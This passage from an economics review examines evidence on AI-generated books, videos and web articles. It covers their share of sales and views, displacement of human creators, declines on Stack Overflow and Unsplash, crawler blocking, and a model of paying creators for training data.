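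The gap in copies sold is probably smaller than 61%. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated from older books that sales are proportional to the number of ratings raised to the power 0.667, so a book with ten times the ratings sells about 4.6 times as many copies. If AI books follow the same pattern, 61% fewer ratings means about 47% fewer sales.

Average star ratings are a poor guide to whether reviewers suspect a book is AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. The book with the most such complaints had 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

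Much of the ratings gap between AI and non-AI books reflects who uses AI. In eight subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel followed closely, over 40% of books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, the less successful were more likely to use it. When the researchers compared books by the same author, 35% to 40% of the gap remained.

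### Why the estimated gain to readers fell

In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by "a quarter to a half". In May they put the gain at 0.44% for 2023, 3.26% for 2024 and 7.23% for 2025. The estimates fell mainly because the two versions measure different things.

The January version did not use AI detection. It compared a world in which all books were published under the conditions of 2020–2022 with one in which all were published under those of 2023–2025, and attributed the whole difference to AI. The actual rise from 3.6 million to 6.7 million new books produced a gain of 21%. The researchers then simulated doubling and tripling the earlier output by drawing books at random from the 2023–2025 releases, which produced gains of 24% and 53%.

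Those random draws included both human-written and AI books. According to the later detection results, about 60% of the 2023–2025 releases had no AI text. A simulated tripling to 10.8 million books would therefore contain about 6.5 million non-AI books, compared with an actual total of about 4 million. The "half" at the top of the January range counts a large increase in human writing, which did not happen, as an effect of AI.

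The May version compares the surplus readers get from all of each year's releases with the surplus they would get from the non-AI books alone. This isolates AI's contribution better, but the change does not explain the whole drop. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the research bureau that issues the paper, keeps the January comparison between periods and still gives gains of only about 5% for the actual releases and 10% for a tripling. The calculation must also have changed, but the summary does not explain how.

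It is possible to work backwards from the May figures to how much people used the AI books. In the authors' model, removing books that have a share *a* of all ratings multiplies consumer surplus by roughly

(1 − a)^(1 − σ)

where σ, which they set at 0.443, measures how closely books compete with each other. A gain of 7.23% then implies that *a* is about 12%. The same share also reproduces the gains that the authors report for two other values of σ. So AI books made up 53% of the new titles in 2025 but attracted only about 12% of the ratings, up from about 6% in 2024 and 1% in 2023.

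Even the 7% may be too high, because it assumes that none of the AI books would have been written without AI, and some established authors presumably would have written theirs anyway. It also covers only books released in 2025, so the gain is a much smaller fraction of what people get from all the books they read. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, still finds some value in the extra choice, because books of middling quality make up a large share of sales in genres such as romance and mystery.

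### Whether established authors published less

Reimers and Waldfogel looked for crowding out among the 479,650 books released between 2008 and 2025 in their eight subcategories, which include romantasy, economics and US travel. They grouped authors by debut date and adjusted for the way output normally changes over a career. Authors who debuted between 2010 and 2022 published at a steady rate until mid-2023 and at a higher rate from 2024. According to the abstract of the newest version, these authors' "non-AI output" was stable, so the increase presumably came from books containing AI text.

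On Pixiv, by contrast, established illustrators posted about 10% less than expected. The comparison is loose because only the Pixiv study had a control group. If demand for e-books was growing, authors might have published even more without competition from AI. Authors may also be publishing more because each book earns less.

### Revenue from self-published novels

A major publisher gave Chakrabarty and colleagues daily sales, prices and ranks for about 500,000 Amazon titles, which cover roughly 95% of e-book copies sold there. They took self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluded titles whose sales rank had never been better than 1.5 million, and drew a random sample. They ran the full text of each sampled novel through Pangram's detector. The table shows each group's share of titles, and of sales and revenue up to 90 days after release.

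| | Titles | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

AI-generated genre fiction has an audience. Novels with over 25% AI text sold less than the number of such titles would suggest, but their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. One sold 80,431 copies in a year for $643,000, and eight titles under a single author name brought in $1.7 million.

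The evidence for displacement comes from novels with no AI text. Their average launch revenue, counting only titles that sold at least one copy, fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres. An influx of poorly selling AI books could not by itself have caused the fall, because the average excludes them. Revenue per title rose by 35% in the remaining genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI text had spread latest and least.

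The best-selling AI novels also share more phrasing with existing books than the best-selling human ones do. Among the top 50 in each group, rare expressions found in a handful of earlier books made up 45.0% of the text in novels with over 25% AI text and 37.7% in novels with none. This may make AI novels closer substitutes for what genre readers already like. But the difference is modest, and the measure does not show that a novel copied any particular book.

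### A catalogue that starts near zero

Chakrabarty and colleagues' growth figures are much weaker evidence. They report that the catalogue was 38.3 times as large in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023. About 19.2 times as many titles made a sale, but revenue was only 8.9 times as high. Holloway, in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, misread the last two as rises of almost 20% and less than 10%. The figures mislead even when quoted correctly, because the sample contains no book published before January 2023, so its catalogue starts with a single quarter's releases and can only grow.

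Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter and nothing about the market ever changes. Each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and half as much in each quarter after that, always selling at least one copy. A researcher who ignores everything published before the first quarter will see this:

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles in the catalogue | 100 | 1,300 | 13-fold |
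| Quarterly revenue | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2-fold |
| Revenue per selling title | $1,000 | $154 | −85% |

In the invented market, the number of titles grows faster than revenue, so revenue per title falls sharply even though no author is worse off. In the actual data, revenue per selling title fell by 54% (8.9 divided by 19.2 is 0.46), a smaller drop.

Some of the growth in titles came from a faster rate of release. A constant rate would have produced a 13-fold increase over the same 13 quarters, so a 38.3-fold increase means that the average quarter had nearly three times as many releases as the first. Readers spent nine times as much in 2026 as in 2023 on genre fiction released since January 2023, but the study leaves out the older books they might otherwise have bought, so it can't show whether total spending grew. AI novels' 20% share is also of sales of recent titles only, so their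 share of the whole market is smaller.

The rankings have a similar problem. The researchers report that books with any AI text took about 40% of "Top 25" places by mid-2026, up from almost none. But they ranked only the books in their sample, which has fewer than 400 titles from the first quarter of 2023. In a small genre such as science fiction, the first "Top 25" probably included every sampled title.

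### What the launch windows repair

The finding about seven genres avoids this problem because it compares each novel's revenue from pre-orders and days 0 to 90 after release. In the invented market, novels earn the same amount in their first quarter whenever they come out, so this comparison would correctly show no change. The growing catalogue therefore does not explain the fall in launch revenue.

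The earliest books in the data came out in 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, so comparing equal sales windows cannot show whether revenue per title was falling before generative AI. Launch revenue rose in 2024 for novels with and without AI text, then fell in 2025. The comparison also leaves out later sales. If a crowded market makes readers slower to find good novels, revenue in the first 90 days could fall more than lifetime revenue does.

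Human authors may also have taken sales from one another. Novels with no AI text make up 62.9% of the sample, or about 9,070 titles. That is an average of almost 700 a quarter, compared with fewer than 400 titles in the first quarter, with or without AI text. If the sample reflects actual releases, the number of human-written novels nearly doubled. That increase alone could have lowered revenue per title, unless readers' spending kept up.

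The contrast with fantasy is some evidence that AI played a part, but it relies on one genre, and a fashion for fantasy would produce the same pattern. Other features of the study may hide part of the loss. Books from 2023 had at least about two and a half years to pass the sales-rank filter, while those from 2025 had 18 months at most, so the 2023 group probably includes more slow sellers. And if weaker authors were more likely to switch to AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, the authors left in the no-AI group should have been better than average.

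### Kindle Unlimited

Human-written novels did worst relative to AI ones in genres where many titles are in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's $12-a-month subscription to more than 5 million titles. About half of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample are in Kindle Unlimited.

The subscription could help AI novels in two ways. A reader who must pay $5 for a book may stick to familar names, but a subscriber risks only time by trying an unknown one. Amazon also pays participating authors from a shared fund according to how many pages subscribers read. Pages read in AI novels therefore leave less for everyone else unless the fund grows, as in a pro-rata royalty pool in music.

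Chakrabarty and colleagues divided genres by how many of their titles were in the programme and dropped those in the middle. The lead of human-written novels over AI novels was smaller in the genres with more titles in the programme than in those with fewer, by 8.5 percentage points in share of sales and 8.4 points in share of revenue. This fits the mechanism but does not establish it, because with only eight genres to divide, any other difference between the two groups could be responsible. The researchers do not interpret the result as a causal effect. A smaller lead also doesn't necessarily mean that human-written novels earned less, since AI novels can catch up by attracting extra readers.

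The sales data do not separate subscribers' loans from purchases either, and the study calculates revenue by multiplying all units by the retail price. An author whose readers switched from buying to borrowing could lose income without any fall in measured revenue.

### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies give similar estimates of how much people read AI books. These books received about 12% of the ratings for 2025 releases in one study and made up 12.1% of launch sales in the other.

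The two studies differ on how common AI books are, mostly because they sampled different books. Reimers and Waldfogel include travel guides that have never sold a copy, while Chakrabarty and colleagues cover only fiction with at least some sales. They also use different definitions. Reimers and Waldfogel count a book if its first 1,000 words contain any AI text, while Chakrabarty and colleagues require AI text to make up more than a quarter of the whole book. If Chakrabarty and colleagues counted any AI text at all, the AI share of their titles would rise from 20% to 37%, and with a cut-off of half the text it would fall to 15%. At every cut-off they tried, AI novels had a smaller share of sales than of titles.

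The findings about authors are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose a novelist used to publish two books a year that earned $3,000 each and now publishes three that earn $1,500 each. Reimers and Waldfogel would record a 50% increase in output, and Chakrabarty and colleagues would record a 50% fall in revenue per title. Neither study would show that the novelist's income had dropped from $6,000 to $4,500. If the three books earned $2,000 each, output would still be up and revenue per title down, but the novelist would earn the same $6,000 for more time spent writing.

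Findings conflict on how human-written books have fared. Reimers and Waldfogel find that ratings per non-AI title stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues find that revenue per title fell. Part of the difference may come from how they calculate averages. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithm of ratings, which mainly reflects the typical book. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide total revenue by the number of titles, so bestsellers dominate the result. If nine novels earn $100 each and a tenth earns $10,000, a 30% drop in the tenth's revenue lowers the ordinary average by 28% but the logarithmic one by less than 4%. Successful genre novelists could therefore be losing a lot of revenue while the typical book, which never sold much, does as well as before.

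The ratings for recent books are also less reliable. A book from December 2025 was about four months old when the researchers last checked, so most of its six-year total is projected from older books. Launch revenue is more direct evidence for 2025. It supports the conclusion that human-written genre novels earned less per title than in 2023, but not that AI caused the whole fall or that their authors' incomes fell as much.

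### Data that would settle the dispute

Amazon holds most of the missing data. The most useful would be each author's monthly income since about 2020, combined across pen names and split into purchases and loans. Researchers could then follow the same authors from before ChatGPT and compare genres that AI reached early with those it reached late. Jess Michaels, a self-published author whom Holloway mentions, reports a steep drop in sales as ChatGPT improved. Income records would show whether other established authors in her genre had similar losses, and whether authors in less exposed genres avoided them.

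Total spending by genre, including on older books, would show whether AI novels expanded the market. Kindle Unlimited reading histories would be more direct evidence, because they could show whether subscribers who start reading AI novels read fewer human-written ones or read more overall.

Researchers could make some progress without Amazon's help. Reimers and Waldfogel have estimates of daily e-book sales from mid-2017 to mid-2022, which they used to estimate how ratings relate to sales. Combining these with the publisher's more recent sales data and full-text detection could provide the missing baseline and bring older books into the comparison, but it would still not show what Amazon paid each author for loans.

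## Social video and web articles: how much is AI-generated and how much is seen

TikTok and YouTube Shorts play whatever their recommendation software selects, so AI-generated video can reach a large audience that never asked for it. Web articles are more like books in that readers choose them, but search engines determine which ones most people find. Researchers have measured how much AI-generated video and web text exists and how often people come across it, but hardly anything about what human creators have lost.

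### Audits of video feeds

The best-known figures for video come from Kapwing, a video-editing company. In October 2025, its staff opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 Shorts that appeared. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* counts 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video. Brainrot is often but not always made with AI, so the 33% is not an estimate of AI-generated video.

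Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop (*The TikTok AI Slop Report*). The company concludes that TikTok shows new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube. But the tests were seven months apart, and AI video may have become more common on both platforms in between. The TikTok count also included low-quality clip compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices, and some of these may contain footage that people shot.

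The 59% does not measure AI's share of all viewing on TikTok, because each percentage comes from a single account. A feed adjusts to what the viewer watches and skips, so a tester who lingers on an early AI clip may be shown more of them. The sampling error could therefore exceed the roughly 4 percentage points expected if the 500 videos were independent draws. New accounts are also shown broadly popular videos, while established users get videos matched to their tastes.

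Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos featured on TikTok's pages for popular tags, which shows where the AI videos are concentrated.

| TikTok category | Share classed as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

Of 100 videos tagged #cartoonkids, 97 were AI slop. Someone who makes cartoons for toddlers faces far more competition from AI than someone who reviews clothes.

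*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined search results instead of feeds. In Spain, Germany and Poland, about 25% of the top 30 results on TikTok contained AI-generated imagery, compared with 4.9% on Instagram. About two-thirds of the 183 TikTok posts with AI imagery in the first round were entirely synthetic, and the other 60 mixed it with other material. The comparison between platforms is more reliable than Kapwing's because one team applied the same definition to both, but the percentages depend on the search terms used.

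According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a Facebook vice president has said that the platform treats slop the same as human-made content. A count of AI-generated content in Facebook's feed would therefore be interesting, but no comparable count seems to be public.

### Channels that post only AI video

For its YouTube report, Kapwing also looked at the 100 top trending channels in each country, about 15,000 channels. It identified 278 as AI slop channels, with a combined 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, Daily Dot reports. Those 278 are less than 2% of the channels. Kapwing also cites a Guardian analysis that found that nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content. Both figures can be right, because a channel can grow fast while it is still small.

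The most-viewed AI channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, had 2.07 billion views for its videos of a realistic monkey in human situations. The South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom had 2.02 billion views from about 140 videos, an average of 14 million each. Views are weak evidence of demand when videos play automatically. Subscriptions are better evidence because a viewer has to press a button, and the AI channel with the most subscribers had 5.95 million. These numbers suggest that AI-generated work has more than a negligible audience.

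The earnings estimates are much less certain. Kapwing puts the 278 channels' combined advertising income at $117 million a year and Bandar Apna Dost's at $4.25 million, or roughly $2 per 1,000 views. It took these figures from Social Blade, which applies an average rate to public view counts. Kapwing does not know what YouTube paid these channels or whether all of them carried advertising.

### Sora and Vibes as a test of demand

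In late September 2025, Meta added Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated clips, to its Meta AI app. Days later, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for generating short videos and scrolling through other people's. Sora topped the US App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. Monthly downloads peaked at 3.2 million in November and fell to 1.2 million in January. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at around a million shortly after the launch and soon dropped to less than half that.

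OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). The closure doesn't reflect demand alone, since Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) connects the decision to a change in the company's strategy. The drop in daily users is better evidence of weak demand because it came months earlier.

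Meta's AI feed, Vibes, had about 2 million daily users on November 9, 2025 and was growing by 1% a week, according to *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*. Meta's text-based network, Threads, had 150 million daily users at the time. By February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026).

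Neither feed attracted more than a tiny fraction of the audience of the big social platforms. That suggests few people want to watch only AI video, though people may still enjoy some of it among other things. *Why Sora failed* (2026), by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok. Sora was also a minor source of such videos by then. In *Measured from the feed* (2026), Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues recorded 3.3 million public videos on Sora in 54 days between February and April 2026, equivalent to 22 million a year. They added up the rates published by six other providers and got about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, nearly 300 times as many. That total counts every video generated, and many probably never leave the user's account. But TikTok alone had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025.

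### AI text on new and existing web pages

The most quoted figure for web articles is that AI now writes half of them. It comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies get traffic from search engines. Its original 2025 study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, took English-language articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of its text to AI. Early reports gave the sample as 65,000 articles, but Graphite now gives it as 43,000 on its page. AI articles first outnumbered human ones in November 2024, although their share had already levelled off that May.

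Graphite has since replaced this study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which averages three detectors over 55,400 articles. The AI share reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. It was 49.6% in early 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, so detector errors are unlikely to explain a share near 50%. The choice of pages may matter more, because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl and the sample probably leaves out a lot of human writing, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out.

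Other estimates are lower, partly because they cover other kinds of pages. Researchers at Imperial College London and Stanford, working with the Internet Archive, found that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to heise online's *One-third of new websites are AI-generated*. *Dead Internet Theory Is 17% of the Way to Becoming Reality* reports that 17.6% were entirely AI-generated. According to Visokay and colleagues, Russell and colleagues found AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025, and this use was mostly in small local outlets.

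Including pages from before ChatGPT's launch also lowers the measured share of AI-written pages considerably. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Among pages published since the launch, the share was over a third.

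Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages a month later is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%, even though both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. The most likely reason is that Pew required stronger evidence before counting a page. Pew flagged only about 1% of pages in 2021, whereas Visokay and colleagues' uncorrected detector results were well above zero before ChatGPT existed. Visokay and colleagues also count pages with any AI-edited text and adjust for AI text that the detectors missed. Pew's figure is therefore closer to the share of pages that AI largely wrote, while the higher estimate is closer to the share with any AI-written or AI-edited text.

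Visokay and colleagues also found that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since January 2025. This acceleration seems to conflict with Graphite's plateau. A constant AI share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages, but the rise should slow down. If a fifth of the web were replaced every year with pages that were half AI, the AI share would go from 0% to 10%, then to 18%, then to about 24%. Something other than the AI share of new articles must therefore be driving the acceleration. Graphite counts only articles and listicles, so AI may be spreading on other pages, such as those of small businesses. The least-linked sites, where such businesses are common, account for about four-fifths of the increase.

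### AI articles in search results

Few people visit a random page from Common Crawl. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 to see which articles people might find. The detector it used wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated and misses 0.6% of AI ones. The last column of the table below corrects for those errors.

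| | Classed as AI-generated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in Google's results | 14% | 10% |
| Articles ranked first | 7% | 3% |
| Articles cited by ChatGPT | 18% | 14% |

AI articles made up about half of new articles but only around a tenth of the articles in Google's results. Graphite concludes that AI-generated content does not perform well in search, and it thinks the plateau may have occurred because publishers discovered this.

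The comparison is biased against AI articles because Google's results include articles from before ChatGPT, which people must have written. If a fifth of the articles in the results were newer than ChatGPT and half of those were AI-generated, AI articles would make up 10% of the results even if Google ranked them no lower than human-written ones. A fifth is plausible, since Pew's two percentages imply that newer pages were under 30% of its sample a year later. Google may well favour recent articles, but Graphite does not report the ages of the articles in the results.

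Graphite's other test compares an AI article with a human one that appears for the same search term. The human article tends to rank higher, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this could be because older articles have had longer to collect links from other sites. The study gives a reasonable estimate of how often searchers came across AI articles in mid-2025, but weak evidence that Google or its users prefer human writing. Graphite did not measure visits to the articles.

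### Evidence on human creators' views and pay

The AI-generated share of a feed does not show whether human creators lost views. Suppose someone used to watch 100 human-made clips a day. If they now watch 80 human-made clips and 20 AI clips, human creators have lost a fifth of their views from this person. If they still watch 100 human-made clips and add 20 AI clips, human creators have lost none. AI clips make up 20% of the feed in the first case and 17% in the second, a difference that an audit of 500 videos could easily miss.

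Creators' pay can fall even in the second case if the platform pays from a fixed fund. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes the $200 million fund that TikTok set up for creators in the United States in 2020 and divided by share of views. As more creators joined, one of the better-known ones said he was getting about 2.5 cents per thousand views, half as much as before. This is one person's account from before AI video became common, so it shows that dilution can halve what a creator earns per view, but not that AI videos have done so. TikTok has since expanded the fund into a programme that rewards viral videos, and AI channels can make many attempts at one very cheaply.

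No published study appears to estimate how AI-generated video has affected human creators' views or pay. Using Kapwing's categories, researchers could follow people who made children's cartoons or science videos before realistic video generators arrived, and compare changes in their views, watch time and pay with those of fitness and fashion creators. They would also need total watch time in each category to distinguish displacement from market growth. They should report results for typical creators separately, because averages would mostly reflect the biggest channels. An older study cited in *After One-Click Video* found that the top 3% of YouTube channels took over 85% of views.

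For articles, the equivalent data would be visits to human-written pages and what publishers pay writers, by topic. Graphite found at least 90% AI text in 14.1% of ranked articles about productivity and 4.5% of those about food, so productivity writers could serve as the more exposed group and food writers as the less exposed one. But chatbots also answer readers' questions directly. If they do so more often for productivity than for recipes, productivity writers could lose visitors even if nobody read AI-generated articles.

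## Whether human creators go on supplying new work

Lower pay for human creators affects later AI models only if those creators publish less or stop developers from using what they publish. The evidence on whether they publish less is mixed. Established illustrators on Pixiv uploaded about 10% less than expected after an AI image generator arrived, while established authors on Amazon published at least as much as before.

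The supply of new human work for training can shrink because people make less, publish it elsewhere (perhaps where crawlers can't reach it), or refuse to let developers copy it. A photographer who stops uploading to a site because companies train on its pictures is refusing to supply data. This differs from displacement because it could happen even if nobody looked at AI pictures.

### The Unsplash natural experiment

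Unsplash is a free stock-photo site with about 6 million images. In the summer of 2020, it released 25,000 images for training commercial AI models. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert and four co-authors, compares Unsplash photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary of the study by Esade, the business school where one of the authors works.

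Afterwards, photographers in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images than comparable photographers outside it and were significantly more likely to leave the site. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors. People with more images in the dataset also reacted more strongly, as one would expect if the release caused the fall in uploads.

The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar tools let anyone generate pictures. The photographers in the dataset now understood what companies could do with their work, which is a likelier reason than competition from AI images, since photographers outside the dataset faced that competition too. For the first two years there were also hardly any AI pictures to compete with, so the 40% is mostly or entirely due to photographers refusing to supply new work.

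Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, where the researchers found no significant change in how often they posted. Their posts there should have increased if they had moved their work to Instagram, or fallen if they had given up photography. Most of them probably went on taking pictures but kept them off Unsplash, much as digital artists withheld work from DeviantArt.

The site as a whole lost much less than 40%, because other photographers kept contributing. Over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images by an estimated 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. A site that released everyone's work might lose far more. But the 40% may not apply to a whole site, because people may react more strongly when a company singles them out.

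Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a service that pays contributors and keeps their images out of AI training. The researchers did not ask them why. They may have wanted the money, the protection or both, so the finding does not show that payment alone would have kept them uploading.

### Questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public site where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Its archive is useful for training models that write code, and those models now answer many of the same questions. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites two teams' estimates of how much ChatGPT reduced activity on the site. One team found a 25% fall relative to other websites, and the other found an average fall of 14%, which grew to 27.9% over time. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns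 on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that the 25% fall took only six months and was steepest for the most widely used languages. Chatbots were presumably trained on the most examples of those languages, so this pattern is consistent with people taking their questions to a chatbot.

The questions people still ask are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) sorts them into three levels and tracks each level's share until late November 2025, 156 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. A larger share of advanced questions does not mean people ask more of them. The last two columns below show what would happen if the total fell from 1,000 questions to 100.

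| | Share before ChatGPT | Share in week 156 | Number out of 1,000 | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 335 | 7 |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 533 | 35 |
| Advanced | 13.2% | 58.2% | 132 | 58 |

With a 90% fall in the total, the number of advanced questions would drop by more than half. It would increase only if the total had fallen by less than about 77%.

Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for blockchain programmers, fell by about 90%, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. Chatbots can't be the whole explanation, because the site was losing its experts before chatbots arrived. The most highly rated users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022. Interest in blockchain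 programming may also have changed.

Stack Overflow has also lost people who answer questions. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) counts 2,802 people who answered both before and after ChatGPT's release, 4,506 who answered only before and 611 who answered only after. The number of active answerers fell from 7,308 to 3,413. Some turnover is normal on any site, but more than seven people stopped for each one who started. Those who stayed answered about as often as before.

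This is displacement because an AI-generated answer replaces one that a person would have written, even if nobody publishes AI text. The people who write answers lose readers rather than income, and neither the question nor the answer enters the public archive. A chatbot's developer may keep the question in its own logs, but other developers can't crawl those.

In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) is more optimistic about sites like Stack Overflow. In his economic model, AI supplies contributions similar to those it learned from, which gives people more incentive to make contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises. The harder questions on the site fit that prediction. The loss of more than half the answerers fits it less well, unless those who stopped mostly wrote answers that a chatbot could have supplied.

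Posting in Reddit's advice communities did not fall as it did on Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants. Between the six months from December 2021 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones, but their share rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. It would have had to rise by 5.1 points more to hide even the 8.3% decline that an earlier study reported.

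Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT's launch and found that posting trends in the communities were already diverging. Posts in communities for casual curiosity, where people ask strangers to explain things or identify objects, fell by 18.3% after the launch, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the same hobby groups. The 25% estimate for Stack Overflow could include a similar earlier trend, since comparing the site with other websites does not remove problems peculiar to Stack Overflow. Such a trend is a less convincing explanation for why questions got harder just as chatbots became able to answer the easy ones.

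### Sites that block AI crawlers

A website's owner can refuse to supply training data without removing anything from the site. Most sites have a public file called robots.txt that specifies which pages crawlers may copy. Crawlers can ignore this request, and it doesn't affect copies that developers already have.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of websites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. Blocks on GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, increased after the company announced it in summer 2023, and blocks on other AI companies' crawlers have increased since those crawlers launched. The share of sites that block Google's search crawler stayed stable from 2023 to 2025, so site owners are objecting to AI companies rather than to crawling in general.

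Site owners who want publicity block AI crawlers much less often. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startups' websites and found that 18 (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler and 13 (2.3%) blocked Common Crawl's. Most of the 18 still allowed AI search crawlers, presumably because startups want chatbots to mention them.

These percentages give a national newspaper and a one-page company site equal weight. If the owners of the most carefully written sites are more likely to block crawlers, the 9.5% figure understates how much good writing a training corpus loses. Some news sites block every popular AI crawler except one, because they have a licensing deal with its owner. OpenAI reportedly spent about $250 million on material from The Wall Street Journal (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025, *GenAI vs. Human Creators*). Such deals shrink the supply for Common Crawl and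 for developers who can't afford a licence, but not for the buyer.

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers is refusing to supply data, but it may be doing so because AI text has already taken part of its audience. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from the publishers whose articles they summarised.

### How payment can cost creators their sales

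The most common proposal for keeping human work available is to pay creators when developers train on it. Payment might satisfy a photographer who objects to unpaid use, but it gives programmers little reason to post questions publicly when a chatbot can answer them in seconds. It can also change how a platform treats the creators it pays. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside an image generator trained on them, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do.

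The model has two creators, one better than the other, whose styles sit at opposite ends of a line. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between them. This example uses the paper's values, scaled to 1,000 customers and $100 per unit of value. A picture in exactly the style a customer wants is worth $70 if the better creator made it and $40 if the weaker one did. Its value falls as the customer's taste gets further from the creator's style, by $100 at the far end of the line. The platform charges the same price for both creators' pictures and gives each creator 30% of the revenue from their own. Before AI, the platform's best price is $27.50. The better creator sells 425 pictures, the weaker one sells 125, and 450 customers buy nothing.

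The platform then adds its generator, which is trained on both creators' work. The generator's pictures match every customer's taste exactly, and their quality is midway between the two creators'. An AI picture is therefore worth $55 to every customer, and the platform charges that price.

If either creator leaves, the platform loses that creator's data, so AI pictures get worse and customers have to work harder on their prompts. The platform could then make at most about $8,600, less than it made before AI, so it needs to keep both creators. How it does this depends on whether it pays for data.

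**Without payment**, supplying training data is a condition of using the platform, as on Reddit and Meta, and creators earn only from their own sales. Staying costs the weaker creator $516. The platform keeps all the money from AI pictures but only 70% from creators' pictures, so it would like to raise the creators' price and send more customers to the generator. At a price of P dollars, the weaker creator sells 10 × (40 − P) pictures, and the platform can raise P only until that creator's income just covers the cost of staying:

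0.3 × P × 10 × (40 − P) = 516

The higher of the two solutions is P = $35.10, at which the weaker creator sells 49 pictures and breaks even. At any higher price that creator would leave and withdraw their data, so the platform has to protect those 49 sales.

**With payment**, the platform also gives creators 30% of its AI revenue, split equally between those who contribute data. The weaker creator can now cover the cost of staying without selling a single picture. The platform can therefore set whatever price brings in the most revenue. The better creator sells 10 × (70 − P) pictures, and each one brings in P − 55 dollars more than the AI picture that the customer would otherwise buy. The platform maximises

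(P − 55) × 10 × (70 − P)

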